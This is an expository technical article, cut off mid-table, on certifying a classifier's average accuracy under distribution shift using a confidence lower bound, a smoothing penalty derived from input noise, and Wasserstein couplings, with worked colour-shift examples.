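# Certifying model accuracy under distribution shift from sampled data: the confidence lower bound and the smoothing penalty

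## What is certified, and the terms needed

Certifying a machine-learning model's accuracy under distribution shift means using test data to compute a lower bound on its average accuracy that holds, at a stated level of confidence, even if the data change by up to a stated amount. A team might test an image classifier on a few thousand labelled pictures, find that it gets 87% right, and expect the same accuracy on next year's pictures. But the 87% is an average over a finite sample, and another sample from the same source would have given a slightly different figure. Next year's pictures may also come from a different distribution, that is, a source with a different mix of cameras, seasons and subjects.

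A change in the source of the data often affects measured accuracy far more than random sampling does. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 pictures, the size of the new ImageNet set, random sampling moves a score by about one point either way at 95% confidence, so chance cannot account for the drop. The models kept nearly the same ranking, and the more accurate ones lost less, which is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning to the old test sets had inflated the old scores. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to a "distribution gap",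 which here meant slightly harder pictures.

Those researchers tried to keep the distribution the same, but Almansour and Tonguz (2026) changed it on purpose in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on one collection of aerial photographs. It correctly classified 98.21% of held-out pictures from that collection and 84.37% of pictures from a second collection, using only the categories the two collections shared.

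### The certificate in one line

The procedure returns a single number:

certified accuracy = lower confidence bound − ψ(ε)

The lower confidence bound is a conservative estimate of accuracy on the original distribution D, from which the tester draws the sample. It is slightly below the observed score to allow for the finite sample. The penalty ψ(ε) is the most that any shift of size ε or less can reduce accuracy. Subtracting the penalty from the confidence bound gives a lower bound on accuracy for every shifted distribution D̃ within ε of D. The tester needs no data from D̃ and does not need to know which D̃ will occur.

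*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) sets out this procedure. The same four University of Maryland researchers published a revised version with the same central theorem at the ICLR conference, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023).

This kind of penalty is hard to derive for an ordinary neural network, because a tiny change to a picture can change the network's answer. Earlier bounds had to assume a limit on how fast the network's output changes with its input, and that limit can become very large for deep networks. Kumar and colleagues avoid this assumption by adding random noise to every input before the model receives it. The penalty then depends on the noise and ε but not on the model, though the certificate applies only to the model with the noise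 added.

### Expected accuracy and the score

The score h(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the model does on an input x with correct label y. For a classifier, it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Other tasks allow values in between. For a model that outlines objects in pictures, Kumar and colleagues suggest dividing the area the predicted and true outlines share by the total area they cover together. If the outlines share 60 pixels and together cover 80, the score is 0.75.

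Expected accuracy is the average score over the whole distribution, E[h(x, y)] with (x, y) drawn from D. Suppose D is an archive of a million photographs and the model gets 870,000 of them right. The expected accuracy is 0.87, whichever 500 photographs end up in a test sample.

Published test scores often don't make clear whether they describe the sample or its source. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the US standards agency's guidance, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty intervals are larger for the wider population because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The certificate concerns population accuracy, first on D and then on D̃.

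### The randomised model

The base model is the trained model, unchanged. The randomised model makes one random change to the input and runs the base model on the result. The change comes from the smoothing distribution, which gives the probability of each altered copy of the input. With colour noise, for instance, every picture gets a random tint before classification, so two runs on the same picture can give different answers.

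Averaging over the noise at a single input gives the smoothed score:

h̄(x, y) = E[h(x′, y)], where x′ is a random copy of x from the smoothing distribution

If the base model recognises a truck for 90% of the random tints, h̄ is 0.9 for that truck, even though each run scores 0 or 1. The certificate bounds the average of h̄ over D, which is the expected accuracy of the randomised model.

Kumar and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee covers overall accuracy, not the stability of any particular prediction. A model with a certified accuracy of 0.77 could misclassify a particular truck under every tint, as long as it does well enough on the other pictures. The figure also does not apply to the base model run without noise. That model may well score higher on the original pictures, since noise makes the task harder, but the certificate does not limit how far its accuracy can fall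 when the pictures change.

In the literature on certified robustness, *randomised smoothing* usually refers to a third model, which takes a vote. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) defines this "smoothed classifier" as returning the class that the base model is most likely to give across noisy copies of one input. Its accuracy can be very different from that of the randomised model, which uses a single noisy run. Suppose a task has two classes and h̄ is 0.6 at every picture. The randomised model is right 60% of the time, while a vote over enough copies is right on every picture. If h̄ is 0.4 everywhere, the randomised model scores 0.4 and the vote scores 0. The guarantee in that literature applies to the aggregated classifier, as *Position* (2025) describes, and covers one input at a time. A later section compares the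 two kinds of certificate.

### Total variation, couplings and Wasserstein distance

The procedure measures the distance between distributions in two ways, and each has its own job.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose one rule tints a picture red, green or blue with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The probabilities of red differ by 0.1, and no other colour or group of colours differs by more, so the total variation is 0.1. Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

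The two smoothing distributions compared here are the random tints of a picture and the random tints of the same picture after a colour shift. If they overlap heavily, the base model receives similar inputs in both cases, so its average score can differ only slightly. The next section proves this.

Kumar and colleagues measure the shift with the Wasserstein distance because it takes account of how far the inputs have moved. Total variation ignores that distance, so it would be nearly useless for measuring the shift itself. If every picture in an archive were recoloured by a barely visible amount, there might be no new picture identical to any old one. The total variation between the old and new archives would then be 1, the same as if static had replaced every picture.

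The idea goes back to a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, and Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, begin from it: how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the least cost. A plan for the move has to say where each bit of sand goes. For probability distributions, the plan is a coupling, a way of drawing pairs so that the first members, taken alone, follow D and the second members, taken alone, follow D̃. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance between the members of a pair under the cheapest coupling. (The name is an accident. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*, credit the distance to the Russian mathematician Leonid Kantorovich and blame "the vagaries of misattribution" for the rest.)

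To see what the coupling does, suppose half the pictures in D have tint 0 and half have tint 1, while half the pictures in D̃ have tint 0.1 and half have tint 1.1. All the pictures have the same label.

| Coupling | Average distance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 with 0.1, and 1 with 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Pairs formed at random | 0.55 |
| 0 with 1.1, and 1 with 0.1 | 1.0 |

All three are legitimate couplings of the same two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, the smallest average that any coupling can reach.

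Every coupling gives an upper limit on the distance, so we can get a usable figure without finding the coupling with the smallest average movement. If 10% of the images move by 2 units and the rest stay the same, the distance is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The true distance can be smaller. For example, if a change turned each of two cat pictures into the other, both pictures would have moved, but the collection would be the same as before, so the distance would be 0.

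The shift size ε limits how far images move on average, but not how far any single image moves. Moving every image by 0.2 and moving only 1% of them by 20 both give an average of 0.2. Kumar and colleagues chose an average because weather and lighting alter some images much more than others, and an attacker can use the whole allowance on the vulnerable ones.

The distance between two examples is defined as infinite if their labels differ, so a coupling that pairs a cat with a dog, even rarely, has an infinite average distance. Therefore, no finite ε covers a change in how common the labels are, such as from 10% cats to 30% cats.

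### The confidence bound

The tester knows only the scores in the sample, not the expected accuracy on D. A one-sided lower confidence bound is a number computed from those scores by a rule whose result exceeds the expected accuracy with probability at most α. "One-sided" means that the rule limits only the probability of overestimating the expected accuracy, so the claim still holds if the expected accuracy is well above the bound. A later section gives the rule.

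With α = 0.001, the confidence is 1 − α, or 99.9%. If 1,000 testers each draw a fresh sample from D and compute a bound for the same model, their bounds will vary with the sample, while the true expected accuracy stays fixed. On average, at most one of the 1,000 bounds will exceed the true expected accuracy.

The 99.9% confidence refers to the sampling, not to how often the model is right. The penalty adds no risk of error, because the theorem behind it holds with certainty. If the tester's sample was not one of the rare misleading ones, the certified accuracy is valid simultaneously for all shifted distributions within ε. The guarantee applies to average accuracy, so a model with an expected accuracy of 0.77 on D̃ can easily score 0.73 on a particular batch of 100 pictures.

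### A running example

The following sections work through one example. Its numbers are invented, and no experiment lies behind them.

A tester wants to certify an image classifier against colour shifts. The tester uses Kumar and colleagues' colour scale, which defines a shift by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The shift multiplies each colour's intensity by 2 to the power of its number, then rescales the picture so that its brightest value is 1. The size of the shift is the length of the vector of these three numbers. A shift of size 0.2 in red alone strengthens red by about 15% relative to the other two colours. Under the smoothing distribution, the three numbers are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0.

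| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Noise level σ | 0.8 |
| Shift size ε | 0.2 |
| Independent images n | 100,000 |
| Images scored right, one random tint each | 87,500 |
| Allowed error probability α | 0.001 |

The observed average score is 0.875, and its lower confidence bound is about 0.872. Subtracting the penalty of about 0.0995 gives a certified accuracy of about 0.772. The following sections derive these figures. With 99.9% confidence, the randomised model has an expected accuracy of at least 77.2% on every distribution within an average colour shift of 0.2 from the original. The certified accuracy is about ten points below the observed score. The finite sample accounts for about a third of a point of that gap, and the penalty accounts for the rest.

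## Why a shift of size epsilon costs at most psi(epsilon)

The penalty comes from a theorem about averages. Kumar and colleagues prove that replacing the original distribution D with any shifted distribution D̃ within Wasserstein distance ε changes the randomised model's expected accuracy by at most ψ(ε):

|E_D[h̄(x, y)] − E_D̃[h̄(x, y)]| ≤ ψ(ε)

In the running example, ε is 0.2 and ψ(ε) is 0.0995. If the randomised model has an expected accuracy of 0.875 on D, its expected accuracy on D̃ lies between 0.7755 and 0.9745.

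The theorem has four conditions:

- The score h always lies between 0 and 1.
- The shift changes inputs but not labels.
- For any two inputs, the total variation between their smoothing distributions is at most ψ(d), where d is the distance between the inputs.
- The function ψ is non-decreasing and concave. Non-decreasing means that a longer distance never has a smaller penalty. Concave means that the curve flattens or stays straight as the distance grows, and never gets steeper.

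The constant function ψ = 1 always meets the last two conditions, because it is concave and total variation never exceeds 1, but it would certify nothing. The next section gives useful formulas for particular kinds of noise.

### The proof

D and D̃ are separate collections, and nothing so far connects a picture in one to a picture in the other. The coupling with the smallest average distance makes the connection. Its first members follow D, so averaging h̄ over them gives the expected accuracy on D. Its second members follow D̃, so averaging h̄ over them gives the expected accuracy on D̃. The difference between the two accuracies is therefore the average, over all pairs, of h̄(x₁, y₁) − h̄(x₂, y₂). It is now enough to compare one picture with its partner. (If no coupling reaches the minimum exactly, couplings that come arbitrarily close give the same result, because a concave ψ has no jumps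 at any ε above 0.)

The two pictures in a pair must have the same label, because the average distance here is finite. As the previous section explained, it would be infinite if the coupling mismatched labels even rarely.

For one pair x₁ and x₂ with shared label y, the base model receives a random copy of x₁ in one case and of x₂ in the other. The two tinting rules from the previous section gave red, green and blue the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one case and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the other, so their total variation is 0.1. A base model that is right only on red pictures has an average score of 0.5 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second, a loss of 0.1. A base model that is right on red and blue scores 0.7 under both rules and loses nothing.

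No score between 0 and 1 can lose more than 0.1 here. The most harmful score is 1 wherever the first rule has the higher probability and 0 wherever the second does, and the loss is then exactly the total variation. For any pair, it follows that

|h̄(x₁, y) − h̄(x₂, y)| ≤ total variation between the two smoothing distributions ≤ ψ(d(x₁, x₂))

This step is why the score is limited to between 0 and 1, because a score between 0 and 5 could drop five times as much.

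The accuracy difference is at most the average of ψ(d) over pairs, but the tester knows a limit only on the average of d. Because ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ(average distance), by Jensen's inequality. The average distance is at most ε and ψ is non-decreasing, so the accuracy difference is at most ψ(ε). For example, if the true shift is only 0.1, the loss is at most ψ(0.1), or about 0.050, so a tester who allowed for 0.2 has subtracted more than necessary but still has a valid bound.

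The whole argument fits on one line, with E an average over pairs:

|E[h̄(x₁, y) − h̄(x₂, y)]| ≤ E[ψ(d(x₁, x₂))] ≤ ψ(E[d(x₁, x₂)]) ≤ ψ(ε)

Polyanskiy and Wu (2014) used the same argument earlier in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, which studies how quickly information is lost as a message passes through a chain of noisy relays. They used a coupling and Jensen's inequality to bound the total variation between two distributions after adding noise to both, in terms of the Wasserstein distance between the original distributions. For Gaussian noise, their bound is the same ψ(ε). Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to labelled data and to distances such as the colour scale.

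### Why the penalty curve must be concave

Because ψ is concave, concentrating a shift on a few pictures does no extra damage. Each row of the table below has an average movement of 0.2. The middle column uses the ψ of the running example, and the last uses a hypothetical convex curve, d²/4, which gets steeper with distance.

| Pictures that move | Average of ψ(d), running example | Average of d²/4 |
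| --- | --- | --- |
| All, by 0.2 | 0.0995 | 0.01 |
| Half, by 0.4 | 0.0987 | 0.02 |
| One in ten, by 2 | 0.0789 | 0.10 |

With the concave curve, the first row has the largest value, so ψ(0.2) is an upper bound on the other two. With the convex curve, a tester who used the value at the average distance would subtract 0.01, but a shift that moved one picture in ten could lower accuracy by 0.10.

The ICLR version of the paper by Kumar and colleagues mistakenly calls ψ "convex" once in explaining the theorem. Its definition and proof both require a concave function, as does the 2022 version, and Jensen's inequality is reversed for a convex function.

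For some noise distributions, the total variation isn't concave in the distance. If the noise has several separate peaks, for example, the overlap can shrink as the input moves and then grow again when the peaks line up. Polyanskiy and Wu deal with this by using the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the original. The envelope is a valid ψ, but it makes the penalty larger at some distances.

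### What the theorem covers

The bound is two-sided, so accuracy can't rise by more than ψ(ε) either. The certificate needs only the lower side, but the upper side matters if the tester has data from the shifted distribution and wants a conclusion about the original one. Kumar and colleagues use it this way for deliberately poisoned training data.

A single value of ψ(ε) also covers every D̃ within ε. Each D̃ has its own best coupling, but the proof uses only that coupling's average distance, so the tester never has to find the coupling itself. The bound holds even if an attacker studies the model before choosing the worst D̃, as long as the average size of the alterations is at most ε.

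The only thing the attacker must not know is the random noise the model will add. The proof compares fresh noise around x₁ with fresh noise around x₂. An attacker who saw the noise in advance could choose an alteration to cancel it, and the comparison would no longer describe what the base model receives. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states this condition for a related certificate. The attacker there knows the model's architecture and parameters and the unaltered input, but the system draws new noise for every query after the attacker has chosen the alteration.

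The base model can be anything, because it enters the proof only through h, and the proof uses only the range of h. For example, a classifier's answer might flip between right and wrong each time the red intensity changes by a thousandth, which leaves no useful limit on the sensitivity of its output. But a random tint with σ = 0.8 covers a great many of these flips, so h̄ stays close to 0.5 whether or not the picture has shifted. Kumar and colleagues call their result a "Lipschitz-like" bound, meaning a limit on how fast an output can change with its input. Here the output is the expected accuracy, the input is the data distribution, and the limit comes from the noise alone.

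### How tight the penalty is

A valid upper limit could still be far above any loss that can occur. The figures here are new calculations for the running example, not published results.

Let D contain a single picture and D̃ a single recoloured copy of it, at a distance of 0.2. Suppose the base model is right exactly when the tinted picture it receives is nearer to the original than to the copy. The boundary between right and wrong answers is then a flat surface halfway between the two pictures. The model is right on a randomly tinted original with probability Φ(0.125) = 0.5497, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and on a randomly tinted copy with probability 0.4503. Expected accuracy falls by 0.0995, which equals ψ(ε), so no smaller penalty would be valid for every base model and every shift of this size.

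That model is right only 55% of the time, however, and the classifier in the running example is right 87.5% of the time. A formula from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, helps to show whether a better model could justify a smaller penalty. They considered a base classifier that is right on a share p of the noisy copies of an input, and looked for the one that does worst after the input moves a distance d. With Gaussian noise, the worst classifier again has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and its accuracy after the move is

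Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Cohen and colleagues worked with noise added to pixels, but the formula also applies to the colour scale, since the three colour numbers have Gaussian noise too.

A move of 0.2 with σ = 0.8 gives d/σ = 0.25. This can lower h̄ by up to 0.0995 for a picture with h̄ = 0.55, 0.059 for one with h̄ = 0.875, and 0.009 for one with h̄ = 0.99. A small move can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on a picture that the model recognises under almost every tint.

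Accuracy and movement can both vary between pictures. The running example's 0.875 and 0.2 are averages, so the penalty may differ from the 0.059 that the reasoning above suggests. Each row of the next table has a mean accuracy of 0.875 on D and a mean movement of 0.2.

| Smoothed scores on D | Pictures that move | Greatest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.875 | All, by 0.2 | 0.059 |
| All 0.875 | 15%, by 1.33 | 0.086 |
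| 36% at about 0.65, the rest at 1 | The 36%, by 0.56 | 0.098 |

The last row comes within 0.002 of ψ(ε). A sharper theorem could therefore barely improve the bound for a tester who knows only the mean accuracy and the mean movement.

Knowing how h̄ varies from picture to picture would help somewhat more. If every picture had a smoothed score of 0.875, the greatest possible loss would be 0.086, no matter how the shift divided the movement among the pictures, and the certified accuracy would rise by more than a percentage point. But the certification sample has only one random tint per picture, scored 0 or 1, so a sample with 87.5% correct answers looks the same whether every picture has h̄ = 0.875 or the scores vary as in the last row. The tester would have to score each picture under several tints to tell these cases apart.

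*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) instead uses Lagrangian relaxation to bound a particular smoothed classifier's loss under the worst distribution within a Wasserstein limit. The relaxation replaces the fixed limit on movement with a deduction from the objective for each unit of movement, which makes the optimisation easier. The resulting bound depends on the model's own loss, so it is less simple than a penalty that is the same for every model.

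### Smaller penalties for more limited shifts

Sometimes the tester knows more about the shift than its average size. Suppose a fault affects only some of the cameras, so that at most a share t of the pictures changes. Polyanskiy and Wu apply Jensen's inequality to the changed pictures alone. Their average movement can be as large as ε/t, but they make up only a share t of the total, so the loss is at most

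t × ψ(ε/t)

With the running example's values and t = 10%, the penalty falls from 0.0995 to 0.079. With t = 5%, it is 0.049, barely below the 0.05 of accuracy lost if the model failed on every changed picture. The same coupling has to satisfy both the limit on the share of changed pictures and the limit on average movement. Polyanskiy and Wu also give a matching example, in which two distributions have most of their probability at the same point and each has the rest on a different side of it. It shows that for Gaussian noise, no general formula using only these two limits can give a smaller penalty.

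The tester can also subtract less if no picture moves by more than a fixed distance r. The formula from Cohen and colleagues then applies directly to the mean accuracy. The accuracy after a move, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), is a convex function of p, so for a given mean, the loss is greatest when all pictures have the same smoothed score. With r = 0.2, a mean accuracy of 0.875 can fall by at most 0.059. Starting from the lower confidence bound of 0.872, the tester could certify an accuracy of about 0.812 instead of 0.772.

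Researchers have used this form of the bound in conformal prediction, which uses a held-out sample to keep the average error rate on future inputs below a chosen level. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) applies the Gaussian formula to coverage, the proportion of cases in which a set of predicted labels contains the right one, using only one noisy copy of each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of error. To keep an error rate below 5% when an attacker can move every input by up to r, their single-copy version sets a stricter target of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on the unaltered data. This target is about 2.7% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the values they use on ImageNet.

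Limiting how far every picture moves is a much stronger assumption than limiting the average movement. If fog recolours one picture in fifty by 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the average movement is 0.1, so the Wasserstein certificate for ε = 0.2 still holds, but the per-picture certificate with r = 0.2 does not apply.

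## Choosing the noise and computing its penalty

The theorem holds for any noise with a suitable ψ, so the tester has to choose the noise and derive its ψ. The work goes in this order:

1. Name the change to guard against, such as a change in colour balance.
2. Describe the change with a few numbers, called parameters, such as one each for red, green and blue.
3. Choose a distance, which measures the size of a set of parameters.
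4. Choose random noise in the same parameters.
5. Derive ψ from the overlap between the noise and a shifted copy of it.

The noise has to use the same kind of transformation as the shift being certified. Colour noise, for example, gives no protection against blur. A randomly tinted sharp picture is never identical to a randomly tinted blurred one, so the total variation between the two smoothing distributions is 1. A later section covers shifts outside the chosen transformation.

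### Why the parameters are enough

Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 intensity values, and it would be hard to compute the total variation between two distributions of such pictures directly. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by requiring *additive composability*, which means that two transformations in a row equal one transformation with the summed parameters. If T(x, θ) is the picture x transformed with parameters θ, the condition is

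T(T(x, θ₁), θ₂) = T(x, θ₁ + θ₂)

Setting every parameter to zero must also leave the picture unchanged. The distance from x₁ to x₂ is the length of the shortest parameter vector that turns x₁ into x₂, or infinity if no vector does.

Suppose θ turns x₁ into x₂, and let δ be the random noise. The noisy copy of x₂ is

T(x₂, δ) = T(T(x₁, θ), δ) = T(x₁, θ + δ)

So a noisy copy of x₂ is also a noisy copy of x₁, made with noise that has moved by θ. The only difference between the two cases is whether the parameters come from δ or from θ + δ. Turning the parameters into pictures can't make the two cases easier to tell apart, because any event about the pictures is also an event about the parameters that produce them. This gives Lemma 1 of Kumar and colleagues:

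total variation between the smoothing distributions at x₁ and x₂ ≤ total variation between δ and θ + δ ≤ ψ(distance)

For colour shifts, the problem shrinks from thousands of pixel values to three numbers.

The colour scale uses powers of two to satisfy the lemma's condition that parameters add when one change follows another. Successive changes of intensity multiply their factors, and 2^θ₁ × 2^θ₂ = 2^(θ₁ + θ₂). The parameters still add when the picture is rescaled to a maximum of 1, because each rescaling divides all three colours by the same number. For example, suppose the highest red, green and blue values in a picture are 0.5, 1 and 0.25. Doubling red gives 1, 1 and 0.25, and doubling it again gives 2, 1 and 0.25, which rescales to 1, 0.5 and 0.125. Quadrupling red in one step gives the same result.

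The rescaling is also why the distance uses the shortest vector. Adding the same number to all three parameters leaves the picture unchanged, so a shift of 0.2 in red alone, (0.2, 0, 0), produces the same picture as (0.133, −0.067, −0.067), which has a length of 0.163. A tester who counts this shift as 0.2 slightly overstates the distance, but the certificate remains valid.

### Transformations that do not add up

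Many ordinary changes to pictures fail the condition, at least in their most natural form. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies individual predictions against such changes and calls a transformation "resolvable" if applying it twice equals applying it once with some other parameters. Additive transformations are the special case in which those parameters are the sum. Gaussian blur is additive if its parameter is the squared radius of the blur. Changing brightness and contrast together is resolvable but not additive. If the transformation adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by e^k, applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives a total contrast of k₁ + k₂ but a total brightness of b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂. The first transformation therefore rescales the brightness noise as well as shifting it, so Lemma 1 no longer applies. *TSS* derives a separate correction for Gaussian noise, and *General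 Lipschitz* (2023) gives a numerical procedure for resolvable transformations and their combinations.

Rotation isn't even resolvable, because a rotated picture has to be fitted back onto the pixel grid. Li and colleagues show that rotating a picture twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°. Moving a picture sideways also fails the additive condition if black fills the gap, because the pixels pushed off the edge are lost.

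Kumar and colleagues also certify changes in brightness and saturation, but their lemma for this transformation allows only parameters of zero or more. The transformation adds a multiple of the picture's average saturation to every pixel, does the same for brightness, and then rescales. With an average saturation of 0.5 and a parameter of −1, it would subtract 0.25 everywhere, so a pixel with a saturation of 0.1 would end up at −0.15, which is not a valid value. Positive parameters avoid this, and the noise for this transformation is also never negative. The certificate therefore doesn't directly cover a shift that raises brightness and lowers saturation at once.

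Clipping, which replaces every value above 1 with 1, breaks additivity too. Doubling a red value of 0.8 gives 1.6, which clips to 1, and halving that gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. The colour scale avoids clipping by rescaling, but it can't avoid rounding. Most picture files store each intensity in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so halving an intensity of 101 gives 50 or 51, and doubling that gives 100 or 102 instead of 101.

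The effect of rounding on the certificate depends on when it happens. If the system rounds after adding the tint, the rounding counts as part of the base model, and the theorem allows any base model. But if a camera's colours shift before it stores the picture in 8 bits, there may be no parameter vector that turns the old picture exactly into the new one. The distance is then infinite, so strictly speaking no finite ε covers the shift.

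Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, faced the same difficulty with rotations. They bounded the interpolation error and added a second layer of noise, to the pixel values, to absorb it. A similar approach could cover 8-bit rounding, but it would increase the penalty and probably lower accuracy. For a picture with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, uniformly distributed rounding errors have a combined length of about 0.063. Even if the tint never enlarged those errors, Gaussian pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add about 0.05 to the penalty. Without the second layer, the certificate relies on the assumption that errors of half an intensity step hardly change the model's accuracy. That is plausible for an ordinary network, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

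### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers also round while they calculate, because floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can invalidate a certificate. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and some sums are impossible for a given starting value. The last digits of the noisy value therefore contain information about the original.

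Voráček and Hein built a classifier that looks for these traces. With Gaussian pixel noise of σ = 1, it returned class 1 almost every time for a chosen CIFAR-10 picture. They then raised 512 of the picture's 3,072 values by 1/255 each, a total distance of less than 0.09, and the classifier returned class 1 at most 20% of the time. The penalty formula allows a loss of about 0.035 for this shift, but the actual loss was about 0.8. The formula relies on the two noise distributions overlapping heavily, but here they barely overlapped. In a similar case, they estimate an overlap of at most 0.99 at each of 1,536 positions, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the whole picture.

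One solution for 8-bit pictures is to round the noisy values to whole intensities and draw the rounded values directly from an accurate probability table. The computer never adds noise to a pixel, so the picture leaves no traces. For 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, this took about 22 seconds longer than the usual method. Reusing the same noise for every picture removed nearly all the extra time, but this isn't valid for a certificate of average accuracy because its confidence bound needs independent scores.

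The table of probabilities can't be applied directly to random tints, since a tint changes all the pixels together. A partial remedy is to round the tinted picture coarsely before the base model receives it. Voráček and Hein roughly estimate that even then, single-precision errors could change about 0.3% of noisy pictures at CIFAR-10 size and about 14% at the much larger ImageNet size. Coarse rounding also doesn't correct errors in the program that generates the Gaussian noise.

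For the ordinary networks they tested, certified accuracies from the sound method and the usual one differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found a similar pattern for a certificate that uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change instead of noise. In three normally trained networks, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual perturbation sizes. After Murray altered the weights of the CIFAR-10 network to magnify rounding errors, 7.9% of its certificates were false, although its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Rounding is therefore a serious concern mainly when a model's supplier has a reason to cheat.

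### Penalties for particular kinds of noise

With Gaussian noise, the tester compares a bell curve centred on 0 with the same curve centred on θ. Gaussian noise is equally spread in every direction, so only the length of θ matters, and we can treat the problem as having one dimension. The two curves cross halfway between their centres. The event that separates them best is falling on the near side of this midpoint, which has probability Φ(ε/2σ) under the first curve and Φ(−ε/2σ) under the second, for a shift of length ε. The difference is

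ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 = erf(ε/(2√2σ))

where erf is the error function, a standard function in most numerical software. In the running example, ε/2σ is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, which gives the penalty of 0.0995. Only the ratio ε/σ matters, and for small shifts the penalty is about 0.4 × ε/σ.

For brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues draw each parameter uniformly between 0 and a. Moving one parameter by t leaves a share 1 − t/a of the noise overlapping with its shifted copy. If several parameters move, the shares multiply. For a given total movement, the overlap is smallest when all of it is in one parameter, so the natural distance is the ℓ₁ distance, which is the sum of the absolute movements. The penalty is

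ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1)

With a = 12, a shift of size 1.2 costs at most 0.1.

The shape of the noise matters as well as its spread. The next table gives new calculations for a transformation with one non-negative parameter, such as blur. All three kinds of noise have the same standard deviation σ, and the shift is a quarter of σ. The Gaussian row is for comparison only, since Gaussian noise can be negative.

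| Noise | Penalty formula | Penalty at ε/σ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | ε/(√12 σ), up to 1 | 0.072 |
| Gaussian | 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 | 0.0995 |
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−ε/σ) | 0.221 |

Li and colleagues found that exponential noise generally gave the largest guaranteed range for an individual prediction, but here it has the largest penalty because it is most likely to be near zero, and a shift of θ rules out every value below θ. This comparison covers only the penalty, so the tester still has to find out which noise leaves the model most accurate.

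Some noise has no penalty. A hue shift rotates every colour in a picture by the same angle around the colour wheel. If the noise is a further rotation, drawn uniformly from the whole circle, the result has the same distribution whether or not the picture was shifted first. The total variation between the two cases is 0, so ψ(ε) = 0 for every finite distance. Kumar and colleagues give a similar method for colour shifts. It picks one of the three colour channels at random, scales that channel's highest value to 1 and sets the other two channels to zero. The scaling cancels any earlier change in the chosen channel's intensity.

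With invariant noise, certified accuracy equals the lower confidence bound, however large the colour shift. In the running example, the random-channel noise would certify higher accuracy than the Gaussian tint if its lower confidence bound were above 0.772. But the noise removes information that the model might need. A classifier given only one channel could have trouble telling a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

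### How much noise to use

More Gaussian noise lowers the penalty but usually makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers the confidence bound. The first three rows of the next table give ψ(ε), and the last two show how much each doubling of σ reduces it.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.0995 | 0.1974 | 0.3829 |
| σ = 0.8 | 0.0498 | 0.0995 | 0.1974 |
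| σ = 1.6 | 0.0249 | 0.0498 | 0.0995 |
| Saving from 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.186 |
| Saving from 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.098 |

Raising σ helps only if the lower confidence bound falls by less than the penalty does. In the running example, with ε = 0.2 and a bound of 0.872 at σ = 0.8, raising σ to 1.6 helps only if the bound stays above about 0.822, and lowering it to 0.4 helps only if the bound rises above about 0.970. The penalty at σ = 0.8 is 9.95 points, and adding noise can't lower it by more than that, so it is never worth losing more than 9.95 points of accuracy to add noise. Raising σ by 10% lowers the penalty by about 0.9 points.

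Voráček and Hein measured accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian pixel noise, using a network trained for each noise level, and their results show how quickly accuracy can fall. Subtracting ψ(ε) from their accuracies shows how the best σ depends on the shift, but it doesn't give valid certificates because the accuracies are for a vote over many noisy copies.

| σ | Accuracy of the vote | Minus ψ(0.1) | Minus ψ(0.2) | Minus ψ(0.8) |
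| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.836 | 0.677 | 0.525 | below 0 |
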